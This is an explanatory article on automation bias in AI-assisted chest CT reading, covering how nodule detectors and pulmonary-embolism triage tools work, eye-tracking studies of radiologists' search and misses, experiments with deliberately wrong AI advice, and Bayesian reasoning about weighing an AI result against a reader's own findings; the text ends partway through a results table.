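# Automation bias in AI-assisted chest CT reading

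## Chest CT, AI reading tools and the meaning of automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output more than its reliability warrants, and too little on one's own examination of the evidence. In chest radiology, the system is usually a program that marks suspected lung nodules on a CT scan, or one that moves scans with a suspected emergency up the reading queue. A radiologist who relies too heavily on such a program may accept a mark that the images contradict, or overlook an abnormality because the program didn't mark it.

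The programs are now common, though how common depends on what is counted. In the UK, 75% of radiology departments use AI in some form, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, which every department's clinical director answered. AI helps to interpret images in 58% of departments and to prioritise them in 26%. The overall figure for 2024 was 69%, according to the College's announcement of the results, *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*. These percentages cover all imaging, not chest CT alone, and a department with one tool for one kind of scan counts the same as one that runs AI on everything. For the United States, *Can Artificial Intelligence Really Help?* counts 1,164 authorised radiology tools as of 1 July 2026, but describes widespread clinical adoption as still limited.

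### What the radiologist has to do

A CT scanner takes X-ray measurements from all round the body, and a computer turns them into a stack of cross-sectional pictures called slices. An adult's lungs are very roughly 30 cm from top to bottom. Siemens recommends slices no thicker than 1.25 mm for its nodule detector, and at that thickness the lungs take up about 240 slices. The radiologist scrolls through the stack more than once with different brightness settings, because the setting that shows lung tissue clearly makes the heart and ribs look solid white. Besides the lungs, the radiologist has to check the airways, heart, large vessels, lymph nodes, ribs and spine, and usually the top of the liver and the adrenal glands.

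A chest CT report has to answer the question that led another doctor to request the scan. It also has to mention anything else that matters to the patient. A tool built for one kind of finding therefore covers only part of the job, however good it is.

Ruth, an invented patient, is a 64-year-old former smoker who has had a cough and a low fever for two weeks. Her scan shows a 6 mm nodule near the top of the right lung and a patch of consolidation at the base of the left lung, partly behind the heart.

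A nodule is a small, roughly round opacity in the lung, up to 3 cm across. An opacity is any area that looks whiter than the air-filled lung around it. Radiologists call a nodule solid if it hides the vessels running through it, ground-glass if it is only a haze, and part-solid if it has some of each. Most small nodules are harmless, but some are early cancers. The usual response to a nodule the size of Ruth's is another scan some months later. Consolidation is lung tissue in which fluid, cells or other material has replaced the air. Given Ruth's cough and fever, it probably means pneumonia, and she may need antibiotics today.

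A pulmonary embolism (PE) is a clot blocking an artery in the lung. Hospitals look for one with a different scan, CT pulmonary angiography (CTPA). An injected contrast agent makes the blood in the lung arteries bright, so a clot shows up as a dark gap.

### From scan to box: a nodule detector

Detection tools, which older papers call computer-aided detection or CAD, mark the location of suspected findings. Most nodule detectors first collect too many suspicious spots and then discard most of them. LUNA16, a public contest for nodule algorithms, had a separate track for the second step. *Validation, comparison, and combination of algorithms for automatic detection of pulmonary nodules* (2016) explains that the organisers merged the candidate lists of several published systems because their candidates were likely to complement each other. Teams then competed to remove the false candidates.

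The Siemens detector has the same general build. The US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), cleared it in March 2021, and the consultancy Innolitics publishes the text of the file. In order, the software does the following:

1. It outlines the lungs, so that later steps can ignore the rest of the body. The 2021 version fixed a fault in which the outline left out lung tissue at the very top or bottom. A nodule in a strip like that is lost before the search starts.
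2. A neural network, trained on example images, picks out every spot that might be a nodule.
3. Another network classifies the candidates by how much they resemble real nodules.
4. A filter removes typical false alarms, such as bony bumps that press into the lung, or bits of colon.
5. The software passes the locations that remain to a viewing program, which draws marks over the CT images.

At some point in this chain, a score has to become a yes or a no. In a mammography study, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) used a commercial program that scored each examination from 0 to 100. They counted 40 or more as a flag, a cut-off that an earlier study had chosen so that the program would raise false alarms about as often as an average screening radiologist. A lower cut-off would catch more cancers but also flag more healthy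 women. A nodule detector involves the same trade-off, and if the display shows only candidates that passed the cut-off, one that just missed it is left unmarked, like clean lung.

On Ruth's scan, the candidates might be the nodule, a few places where vessels fork, and a bump on a rib. The classifier removes the forks and the filter removes the bump, leaving one box around the 6 mm nodule. The consolidation is several centimetres across, has no clear edge and looks little like the nodules in the training images, so the tool doesn't mark it, even though nothing has malfunctioned.

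What Ruth's radiologist sees depends on the product. Fujifilm's Synapse Lung Nodule AI, which the FDA (2026) cleared in May, draws a rectangle around each suspected nodule of 4 mm or more. It can also show measurements, and it adds an outline when the mouse passes over the rectangle. Its label covers people having lung cancer screening, so it doesn't cover Ruth, who has symptoms. The label also rules out using the marks without the original CT images or using them to tell benign nodules from malignant ones.

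### From scan to alert: a triage tool

A triage tool flags a whole scan as suspicious and moves it up the reading queue. Suppose Ruth had come to the emergency department suddenly short of breath. She would have had a CTPA, which software such as Aidoc's BriefCase-Triage might have processed before anyone opened it. According to the FDA clearance of July 2024, the program receives a copy of the images and runs its algorithm on a server. If the result suggests a clot, a pop-up appears on the radiologist's screen with a small, low-quality grey preview captioned "not for diagnostic use, for prioritization only". This takes 26 seconds on average.

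The preview has no arrow or box. According to the text reproduced by Innolitics, US regulations define triage software as a device that does not direct attention to a specific place in the original image and does not remove cases from the queue. A radiologist still has to read every scan in full, whether or not the software flagged it.

Aidoc tested the program on 499 CTPA scans from six US sites. It flagged 94.39% of the scans with a clot and, by coincidence, left the same percentage of scans without a clot unflagged. Suppose 150 of every 1,000 patients scanned have a clot. The program would then flag about 142 and miss 8, and it would raise about 48 false alarms. Roughly one flag in four would be wrong, but only about one in a hundred unflagged scans would contain a clot. A radiologist who works with odds like these for a year has good reason to expect an unflagged scan to be clear of clots,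 but that expectation becomes unreasonable if it leads the radiologist to cut the search short.

### Why "no nodules detected" does not mean "normal scan"

An empty result from a nodule detector does not rule out nodules. When Fujifilm tested its software without a radiologist, it missed more than one nodule in five (sensitivity was 78.3%) and placed 0.76 false marks per scan, according to the results table in *Synapse Lung Nodule AI*, Innolitics' copy of the file. *Updates in Lung Cancer Screening* reports higher sensitivity for other AI models, at 86–98%, compared with 68–76% for radiologists, who raised fewer false alarms. These figures vary with the size of the nodules and the choice of test scans, so a product's own figure is a better guide than a general range.

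A tool's target findings are the ones it was built to detect, and any other abnormality is a non-target finding. For the Siemens detector, whose range ends at 30 mm, non-target findings include pneumonia, clots, broken ribs and even a 4 cm tumour, which is more alarming than any nodule. Samsung has tried to deal with this problem on the label of its nodule detector for chest X-rays, which, according to Innolitics, says the tool must not be used on patients who have lung lesions other than nodules. It is hard to see how a hospital could follow that rule, since somebody would have to read the X-ray first to know which patients to exclude.

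Sometimes the software has not analysed the scan. *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography* evaluated a tool that searches for unexpected clots on CT scans done for other reasons. In its first months at a large hospital, the algorithm did not analyse 21.3% of these scans. It found 65.6% of the clots on the scans it analysed, and 60.0% when counting the scans it did not. Unless the display shows whether a scan was analysed, a radiologist can't tell if a missing flag means that the software found no clot or that it never analysed the scan.

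Even good test results may not hold for someone like Ruth. Developers often test nodule detectors on screening scans, which are thin-sliced and fairly uniform. Everyday hospital scans have thicker slices and come from sicker patients, often with consolidation or fluid around the lung, and performance may not carry over to them, according to *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists*. At Massachusetts General Hospital, Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy (2026), in *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, found that an FDA-cleared tool often disagreed with the radiologists' reports. The disagreements alone don't show which was right, but they mean that radiologists regularly have to choose between their own reading and the software's.

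### When the marks appear

In second-reader use, the radiologist reads the scan unaided before seeing the AI output. In concurrent use, the radiologist can see the output from the start. Siemens' earlier version, cleared in 2020, was for second-reader use only. The 2021 version can be used either way, provided the radiologist does a full review after seeing the marks. Fujifilm's tool is for concurrent use.

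With second-reader use, Ruth's radiologist checks both lungs before any box appears, and has already seen or missed the consolidation without prompting. With concurrent use, the box in the right upper lung is there when the scan opens. The radiologist must still review the whole scan, but how thorough that review is depends on the radiologist. Concurrent use can save time. In Fujifilm's test, it cut reading time by about 46 seconds a scan. Experiments are needed to show whether reading unaided first protects against over-reliance.

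A more radical arrangement uses the AI as a prescreener, so radiologists read only the scans it flags as positive. *Updates in Lung Cancer Screening* reports a simulation in which this shortened mean interpretation time from 164 to 143 seconds and slightly lowered the share of people recalled. If Ruth had had the consolidation but no nodule, a prescreening nodule detector could have cleared her scan without a radiologist seeing it.

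A second reader does not always provide an independent check. *Measuring the Impact of AI on Report-Drafting Efficiency in Chest Computed Tomography* describes two Beijing hospitals where a junior radiologist drafts the report, a senior one finalises it, and both can consult the nodule software. If the software fails to mark a nodule and both radiologists rely on it, the senior's review adds less protection than it seems to.

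### Measuring how well someone reads

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a reader calls positive, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that the reader calls negative. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' mammography study has usable numbers for both, because different readers assessed the same 758 examinations, half from women with cancer and half from healthy women. In the table, a case counts as flagged if either of two readers flagged it (or, in the last row, if the AI did).

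| Who read the mammograms | Cancers flagged, of 379 | Sensitivity | Healthy women not flagged, of 379 | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening radiologists | 241 | 64% | 362 | 96% |
| Study radiologists without AI | 318 | 84% | 253 | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 295 | 78% | 322 | 85% |
| AI alone, cut-off 40 | 261 | 69% | 364 | 96% |

Without AI, the study radiologists found 77 more cancers than the original screeners and raised 109 more false alarms. This looks like a difference in decision threshold, or how sure a reader must be before reporting a finding. A stricter threshold gives more misses and fewer false alarms. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think their readers gradually sensed that cancer was unusually common in the set and lowered their threshold without noticing. With the AI output on screen, both of the readers' figures moved towards the AI's. The size of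 this shift is uncertain because the AI session always came second and only three radiologists took part. The percentages do not carry over to chest CT, although the definitions do.

Sensitivity and specificity change with the threshold, so researchers also use the ROC area, which measures how well a reader separates abnormal from normal cases across all thresholds. It is the chance that the reader rates a randomly chosen abnormal case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect reading scores 1. In Fujifilm's chest CT test, 15 thoracic radiologists read 300 screening scans with and without the software, at least four weeks apart. Their average ROC area was 0.768 without the software and 0.835 with it. The software helped readers find nodules, but the test did not score any other kind of finding, so it cannot show whether they got better or worse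 at noticing others, such as consolidation.

### Where the term comes from

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation, where the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied how pilots work with automated cockpit aids in the 1990s. In a 1996 chapter, they described automation bias as using an aid's cues as a shortcut instead of actively seeking and weighing information. They divided the resulting mistakes into omission errors, when a pilot overlooks a problem because the aid did not flag it, and commission errors, when a pilot follows the aid although the other instruments contradict it. In a simulator experiment they published with Mark Burdick in 1999, people with a very reliable but imperfect monitoring aid missed more of the events it did not flag than people with only the gauges did.

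In a 1997 paper, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished misuse of automation, which is over-reliance on it, from disuse and abuse. Disuse means neglecting automation that would have helped. In a reading room, a radiologist who has seen too many false boxes might ignore a true one. Abuse occurs when designers or managers automate a task without regard for how this affects the people who remain responsible.

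In radiology, an omission error means missing a finding because the AI did not mark it, and a commission error means accepting a wrong AI output that the images contradict. If the detector had put a second box on a forking vessel in Ruth's lung and the radiologist had reported a second nodule, that would be a commission error. Overlooking her consolidation because nothing marked it would be an omission error, even though the detector was never meant to find consolidation. Omissions are also harder to guard against here than in a cockpit, because a pilot can check a doubtful reading against another gauge, while a radiologist has to read an entire unmarked scan to be sure it is clear.

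### Reliance that is not bias

*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a statement from five radiology societies, defines automation bias more loosely, as the tendency to favour the decisions of AI systems over human ones. Taken literally, this would include a radiologist who defers to a tool that is better at the task. Relying on a tool that is usually right becomes a bias only when the radiologist trusts it further than its record supports, for instance when a good record on nodules leads the radiologist to trust it on the rest of the scan. The statement also suggests that fatigue and short staffing may make the bias worse. That would matter in the UK, where the Royal College counts a shortfall of 2,313 full-time consultants.

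Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, distinguishes calibrated from uncalibrated reliance. In calibrated reliance, the clinician forms a view first, treats the AI output as one piece of evidence and checks any disagreement. In uncalibrated reliance, the output anchors the clinician's judgement, and the clinician settles disagreements by deferring to it. Sánchez presents these as ends of a scale, not as observed types of clinician. Checking also takes time, and one radiologist reported in the Royal College's census that an acute stroke tool slowed the work down because its output needed checking and was often wrong.

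A single miss proves very little about automation bias, because radiologists also miss things without AI. In the mammography study, readers missed 39 cancers with AI that they had caught without it, and caught 16 with AI that they had missed without it. They would probably have missed some of those 39 on a second unaided reading too, since radiologists sometimes read the same images differently the second time. The evidence for automation bias is that 39 is larger than 16, and it takes hundreds of cases to detect such an imbalance.

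Suppose Ruth's report describes the nodule and recommends a follow-up scan but leaves out the consolidation, and five days later she is in hospital with severe pneumonia. The radiologist may have missed the consolidation because the software drew no box around it. But the patch was also partly behind the heart, where it is easy to overlook, and even without software, radiologists miss a second abnormality after finding a first one, an effect known as satisfaction of search. We could blame the software only if we knew how often comparable radiologists find that consolidation when they read the same scan without the software.

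## How AI marks change where a radiologist looks

Even when a consolidation is visible on a chest CT, a radiologist can miss it in three ways. They might never look at that part of the lung (a search error), look at it without recognising anything abnormal (a recognition error), or notice the patch and decide that it doesn't matter (a decision error). An AI mark, or the lack of one, can affect each type of error.

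### Three kinds of miss

People see fine detail only in a patch one or two degrees across, which is 1 to 2 cm on a monitor 60 cm away. To inspect an image, the eyes jump from place to place, with brief pauses called fixations. An eye tracker, usually a small camera with infrared lights near the screen, records the location and duration of each fixation.

Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine used eye-tracking recordings to classify the nodules that radiologists missed on chest X-ray films. They counted a miss as a search error if the radiologist's gaze never landed on the nodule, a recognition error if it rested within 2.8 degrees of the nodule for less than 600 milliseconds, and a decision error if it stayed longer. According to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, about 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision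 errors, so the radiologists had looked at about 70% of the nodules they missed.

The 600-millisecond threshold between recognition errors and decision errors is a convention. Williams and Drew (2019), in *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?*, set it at one second, which would reclassify some of Kundel and Nodine's decision errors as recognition errors. A long look also doesn't prove that the radiologist was considering a diagnosis.

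A box around Ruth's nodule makes all three errors less likely. It draws the radiologist's eye to the nodule, suggests that it is not a vessel, and gives a hesitant radiologist a reason to report it. The radiologist gets no such help with the unmarked consolidation. One who trusts the tool too much might stop searching before reaching the base of the left lung, or pass over it too quickly to recognise the consolidation. The radiologist might also see the consolidation clearly but dismiss it because it has no box, and a more thorough search would not prevent that error.

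### How radiologists search a chest CT without AI

Radiologists leave much of the lung unsearched even without AI. In *Characterizing search, recognition, and decision in the detection of lung nodules* (2015), Geoffrey Rubin and colleagues tracked the eyes of 13 radiologists reading 40 chest CT scans. The researchers had inserted 157 artificial nodules, each 5 mm across, at random places in the lungs. They counted a piece of lung as searched if the reader's gaze came within 50 pixels of it, or about 3 cm. On average, the radiologists searched 26.7% of the lung in 3 minutes and 16 seconds, although they had been told to search all of it, according to Health Imaging's *Radiologists visually scan just a quarter of lung tissue*.

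Of the readers' 992 correct detections, 990 were in the part of the lung they had searched. But readers still missed many nodules they had looked near, reporting between 47% and 82% of those that came within 3 cm of their gaze. Their overall sensitivity ranged from 0.30 to 0.73. Readers who searched more of the lung tended to find more nodules, with a moderate correlation of 0.62.

With 13 readers and 157 nodules, there were 2,041 chances to find a nodule, and the readers found 992 and missed 1,049. On average, 75% of the nodules fell inside the part a reader searched, so about 510 of the misses, roughly half, were nodules outside it. Since 3 cm is a generous margin, some of the other misses may also be nodules that the reader never looked at directly. Search errors therefore seem to make up a larger share of misses on CT than the 30% that Kundel and Nodine found on chest X-rays, though the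 two studies measured them differently.

About a quarter of the lung counted as searched, yet it contained three-quarters of the nodules, which is odd because Rubin's team had placed them at random. The team considered whether their definition of searched lung was too narrow, but detections further out were extremely rare. Nodules at the edge of vision may attract the eye, bringing the gaze near them more often than chance would predict. *Perception of Lesions in the Gaze Cone Periphery*, a study of six readers by Rubin, Tall and colleagues, found that the area around the gaze in which readers could detect a nodule varied with the nodule's size and the complexity of the lung behind it.

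Part of the difference between readers comes from how they scroll. In *Scanners and drillers* (2013), Trafton Drew, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tracked 24 radiologists searching chest CTs for nodules and found two main habits. "Drillers" keep their eyes on one region of the lung while scrolling quickly through the stack, before moving to another region. "Scanners" search a whole slice before going on to the next. The drillers covered more of the lung, found more nodules and made fewer search errors. Williams and Drew note that decision errors made up a relatively small share of the misses in this work, unlike in the chest X-ray studies.

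Radiologists may respond to a nodule even when they don't report it. In *Non-Conscious Detection of "Missed" Lung Nodules by Radiologists*, DiGirolamo, Sorcini and colleagues (2025) gave 18 chest CTs to six radiologists and six people without medical training. Nine scans were normal, and the other nine contained a total of 16 nodules. The radiologists missed 59% of the nodules, but they looked at the missed ones for an average of 228 milliseconds, compared with 175 milliseconds at the same locations on normal scans. Their pupils were also larger, which is a sign of arousal. The untrained group showed no significant difference in either measure.

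DiGirolamo and colleagues conclude that trained radiologists can detect nodules without being aware of it. Their evidence from gaze duration is stronger than their evidence from the pupils. The untrained group's pupils differed by more than the radiologists' did, in the opposite direction, and that difference was not statistically significant, so the measure is clearly noisy with six people. If the conclusion is right, radiologists come close to noticing some of the nodules they miss, and an AI box might be enough to make them notice. An empty AI result might also make a radiologist less likely to look again, but the study did not test AI.

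### When the AI misses a cancer

The most direct evidence on how wrong AI output affects gaze comes from mammography. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, University of Nottingham, 2026) describes a study of 10 readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers first assessed 60 cases without AI while a camera tracked their eyes. After six weeks, they read the same cases with a commercial program from Lunit that outlined any region it scored 10 or more out of 100.

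The researchers deliberately chose many cases that the AI got wrong. Of the 60 cases, the AI missed the cancer in 14, marked healthy tissue in another 14, and was right about the other 32 (26 with cancer and 6 healthy). It therefore caught 26 of the 40 cancers, or 65%.

On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI (about ten cancers) to 39% with it (five or six). Practice can't explain the fall, because the readers always used AI in the second round, when having seen the cases before should have made them better at finding the cancers.

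On the 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, readers raised fewer false alarms with the marks on screen than without them, and median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. In one example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the 10 readers marked a suspicious area on a normal mammogram when they read it unaided. With AI, only two did, even though the program displayed three marks, with scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. A low score next to a mark may have reassured the readers that the area was probably harmless, in which case these false positives were partly useful advice.

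Both changes mean that the readers called fewer cases suspicious. They would also have done so if they had applied a stricter decision threshold throughout the second round, even if they had paid little attention to individual marks. The eye tracking gives some reason to doubt that explanation. On the missed cancers, the readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without. On the healthy cases with false marks, their fixations lasted 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 without. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports no change in how the readers looked at the images when the AI was right.

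That last result is hard to interpret. A reader who sees no mark can't tell whether the AI has correctly cleared a healthy breast or missed a cancer, so any relaxation ought to appear in both situations. The experiment had only six correctly cleared cases and could easily have failed to detect relaxation in them. Taib and colleagues list this small number among the study's limitations, along with the use of a single product and the readers' limited experience of working with AI.

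They attribute the missed cancers to reduced search effort, but the change in gaze was small. Over a 25-second reading, the median time for cases without any marks, 0.47 fixations per second comes to about 12 fixations and 0.44 to about 11. One fewer fixation seems unlikely to explain why readers missed nearly half of the cancers they had previously found. That fixation could have been the one that would have landed on the cancer, but it seems more likely that many readers looked at the cancer and then passed over or dismissed it. Other mammography research shows that AI can affect the decision itself. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, wrong AI ratings badly misled even very experienced readers.

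The researchers recommend that vendors focus on missing fewer cancers, since readers seem able to dismiss false marks. They also advise against adding marks, because median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more. For a given algorithm, these aims conflict, because lowering the cut-off to catch more cancers also produces more marks.

### When the marks are mostly right

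A larger mammography study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025), had much better results. It tested 12 breast screening radiologists on 150 examinations, half of them from women with cancer. With support from the program Transpara, the average area under the ROC curve rose from 0.93 to 0.97. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%, but neither change was statistically significant. Reading time stayed at about half a minute.

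With AI, the radiologists' fixations covered less of the breast (9.5% instead of 11.1%), and they spent longer looking at the cancers (5.4 seconds instead of 4.4). They did not reach the cancers any sooner. According to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), the marks "functioned like visual cues". In the same release, Gommers suggests that low scores reassured the radiologists and helped them get through clearly normal cases faster, while high scores made them look again.

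The timing of the marks may have limited the harm. *Sharper screening AI boosts radiologist accuracy and focus* reports that the radiologists could choose when to switch the marks on, and that they looked at more of the breast before doing so than afterwards, which is close to using the AI as a second reader. It also reports no significant change in the rates of search, recognition or decision errors, so the study does not show which kind of miss the AI prevented.

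The AI in this study did better alone than the radiologists did with its help, as Wolfe points out in an editorial quoted by AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. He concludes that the radiologists could have trusted it more. In this test set, the average reader relied on the AI too little, which is the opposite of automation bias.

In ordinary screening, fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer, a much lower rate than in either study. Wolfe, in comments reported by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), says that people search differently when disease is rare and miss more of it. A radiologist who expects cancer in every second case has a strong reason to keep looking when the AI marks nothing. That reason is much weaker in everyday screening, so either experiment could understate how much radiologists rely on the software.

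### Why the same shift of gaze can help or harm

Time and attention are limited, so a radiologist who spends longer on marked areas will usually spend less on the rest of the scan. This is a good use of time if the abnormality is in a marked area, but it takes attention away from any abnormality the AI didn't mark.

The same reader behaviour can produce a net gain or a net loss, depending on how many cancers the tool marks. Suppose a correct mark raises a reader's chance of reporting a cancer by 10 percentage points, a figure invented for this example, and the absence of a mark lowers it by 32 points, as in Nottingham. If the tool marks 90 out of every 100 cancers, the reader reports 9 more because of the marks and misses about 3 more because marks are absent, so the tool helps overall. If it marks only 65, the reader reports 6 or 7 more and misses about 11 more.

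An overall improvement can therefore hide a loss among the unmarked cases. Researchers have to report those cases separately to find it, as Taib and colleagues did. The example assumes that the loss per unmarked cancer is the same with both tools, but it might be larger with the better one because people have more reason to trust it.

In *When and why might a computer-aided detection (CAD) system interfere with visual search?* (2012), Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe ran laboratory experiments with people who were not radiologists. Participants searched for targets hidden in artificial visual noise, some with the help of a simulated detection tool that marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the distractors. When the tool showed where a target might be, it improved performance overall, but people with the tool missed more of the unmarked targets than people without it and examined less of the image.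 In a second experiment, the tool helped people identify what they were looking at. People with the tool again examined less of the image, but they did not do significantly worse on unmarked targets.

### From flat images to chest CT

In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) asked three radiologists to read 180 chest X-rays with boxes on screen from the start and then, at least two weeks later, without them. The boxes imitated a tool with 80% sensitivity and specificity. When a box correctly surrounded a nodule or mass, the radiologists looked at it 1.3 seconds sooner and for 1.3 seconds longer. They also took almost 5 seconds longer per image and covered about 10 percentage points more of the lungs, whereas coverage had gone down in the mammography study by Gommers and colleagues.

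The order of the sessions may explain some of this, because every radiologist read with the boxes first and people tend to speed up with practice. The gaze analysis also included only images with a correct box, so it does not show how radiologists searched when the simulated tool had missed something.

Accuracy on X-rays that had a nodule or mass but no box differed greatly from one reader to another. Of 12 such images, one radiologist found the abnormality in 8 during the session without boxes and in only 2 during the session with them. The other two radiologists each did slightly better in the session with boxes. The radiologist who did worse was also the fastest of the three, covered the least lung, and agreed with the simulated tool in about 95% of all cases. Three readers and 12 images are too few to show that fast readers are more prone to omission errors, but these results show how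 an average could conceal one person's heavy reliance on a tool.

Eye-tracking evidence on detection tools for CT is scarce, and some of it comes from scans of the colon. In CT colonography, readers look for polyps in a computer-generated view that moves through the inside of the bowel. In one experiment, 42 readers watched videos of this view with and without detection marks. With the marks, readers looked at the polyps sooner, after a median of 0.48 seconds instead of 0.58, and correct identifications rose from 74% to 87%. For inexperienced readers, the marks also held attention longer. Since each video contained only one polyp, the experiment could not test whether a mark on one polyp makes readers miss another.

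Chest CT differs from mammography and chest X-rays in ways that could make the effect of AI stronger or weaker. A mammogram can be displayed whole, but a radiologist usually sees only one slice of a CT stack at a time. At a slice thickness of 1.25 mm, a 5 mm nodule appears on about four of the 240 slices that cover the lungs. If the radiologist scrolls through the lungs in 30 seconds, the nodule is on screen for half a second in each pass. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance* reports that the area in which readers can notice a nodule without looking straight at it is also smaller on CT, at 2.7 degrees compared with 5 degrees on chest X-rays.

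Scrolling has advantages too. Williams and Drew explain that a nodule seems to flicker in and out of view as the slices go past, while a blood vessel appears to slide across the screen. Sudden changes like the nodule's flicker attract attention. CT also separates structures that overlap on a flat image.

These differences suggest, but do not prove, that AI marks affect search more on chest CT than on mammograms. Rubin's readers never looked near a quarter of the nodules, so correct marks could prevent many search errors. But a radiologist who goes straight from one mark to the next could leave even more of the lung unsearched. The Nottingham figures cannot be used to estimate the size of that loss, because the fall from 71% to 39% depends on the mammograms selected, the program and the readers.

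If Ruth's consolidation were 5 cm tall, it would appear on about 40 slices, and the radiologist would scroll past it several times. The radiologist would be less likely to never look near it than with a 6 mm nodule, but this could still happen if they mostly followed the marks. Recognition and decision errors seem the greater danger, especially if the radiologist is concentrating on nodules, since people can look straight at something and fail to notice it when they are attending to something else (inattentional blindness).

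## How a radiologist weighs the AI's answer against their own

Some misses happen after the radiologist has noticed an abnormality and must decide what it is. When an AI result is on the screen, the radiologist has to combine it with their own judgment. To say that a radiologist relied on the software too much, we need to know how much reliance would have been right.

### Combining two opinions correctly

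Suppose Ruth has a CTPA for sudden breathlessness. The radiologist sees a suspicious vessel in the right lung, but the triage tool hasn't flagged the scan. Assume that one in ten patients with Ruth's symptoms has a clot, and that the tool flags 85% of scans with a clot and 1% of scans without one. Assume also that radiologists see a vessel this suspicious in 80% of patients with a clot and 4% of patients without one, which makes the finding 20 times as common in patients with a clot.

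The table starts with 1,000 such patients and narrows them down as the evidence comes in. The last two rows are alternatives.

| Patients who fit the description | With a clot | Without a clot | Chance of a clot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with these symptoms | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Radiologist sees a suspicious vessel | 80 | 36 | 69% |
| Suspicious vessel but no flag, if the tool misses 15% of these clots | 12 | 36 | 25% |
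| Suspicious vessel but no flag, if the tool misses half of these clots | 40 | 36 | 53% |

The general rule behind the table is Bayes' theorem, which is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the radiologist's finding × likelihood ratio of the AI result

The odds are the chance of a clot divided by the chance of no clot, so a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. A likelihood ratio is how many times as common a finding is in patients with the disease as in patients without it. For the suspicious vessel it is 20. The AI raises no flag in 15% of patients with a clot and 99% of patients without one, so the ratio for a missing flag is 15% divided by 99%, or about 0.15. Multiplying 1/9 by 20 gives odds of 2.2, which is a 69% chance. Multiplying again by 0.15 gives odds of 0.34, which is a 25% chance.

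On these figures, a radiologist uses the software correctly by lowering the estimated chance that Ruth has a clot from 69% to 25% when the software doesn't flag one. If she does have a clot, the missing flag made the estimate less accurate, but only through bad luck. Lowering the estimate to 5% would be automation bias, because the missing flag doesn't justify so large a drop.

The multiplication is valid only if the software's errors are independent of the radiologist's. Among patients with a clot, the software must be no more likely to miss clots that look doubtful to the radiologist than other clots. This condition is hard to meet because both work from the same images. A small clot in a thin branch artery, or blurring from the patient's breathing, makes errors more likely for both. If the tool catches only half of the clots that look like Ruth's, the absence of a flag is much weaker evidence,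 and the right answer is about 53%.

The tool's overall sensitivity could still be 85% if one clot in five were of the difficult kind and the tool caught 94% of the others. A radiologist who knows only the overall figure would put the chance of a clot at 25% and might leave it out of the report, even though the evidence makes a clot slightly more likely than not.

### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

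Radiologists don't do this calculation when they read scans, so several research teams have deliberately put errors in AI output to see how far radiologists follow it.

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw a suggested category for each mammogram, supposedly from an AI system. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

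When the AI's suggestion was correct, about 80% of the ratings were correct, regardless of the radiologist's experience. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave the correct category 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high.

These figures compare ratings made with wrong advice to ratings made with right advice, so they don't show how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have rated correctly by themselves. A wrong category also isn't always a clinical error. Confusing category 1 (nothing abnormal) with category 2 (a harmless finding) would rarely change a woman's care.

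In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart, and decided each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT. Half of the X-rays showed a lung cancer. The first session had no AI. In the other three, each image had a "Normal" or "Abnormal" label in the corner, which the experimenter also read aloud.

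One of the researchers, rather than real software, had chosen the labels, including "Normal" for four of the X-rays with cancer and "Abnormal" for eight healthy ones. The labels were the same in all three AI sessions. In one session, the researchers told the radiologists that the patient's file would keep the AI result, and in another that it would not. In the last session, they said the file would keep the result, and a box also surrounded the suspicious area on X-rays labelled abnormal. The researchers left one radiologist out of the analysis for not fully believing the cover story.

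| Session | Cancers missed, of those labelled "Normal" | False alarms, of healthy X-rays labelled "Abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result deleted from the file | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept in the file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result kept, with a box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

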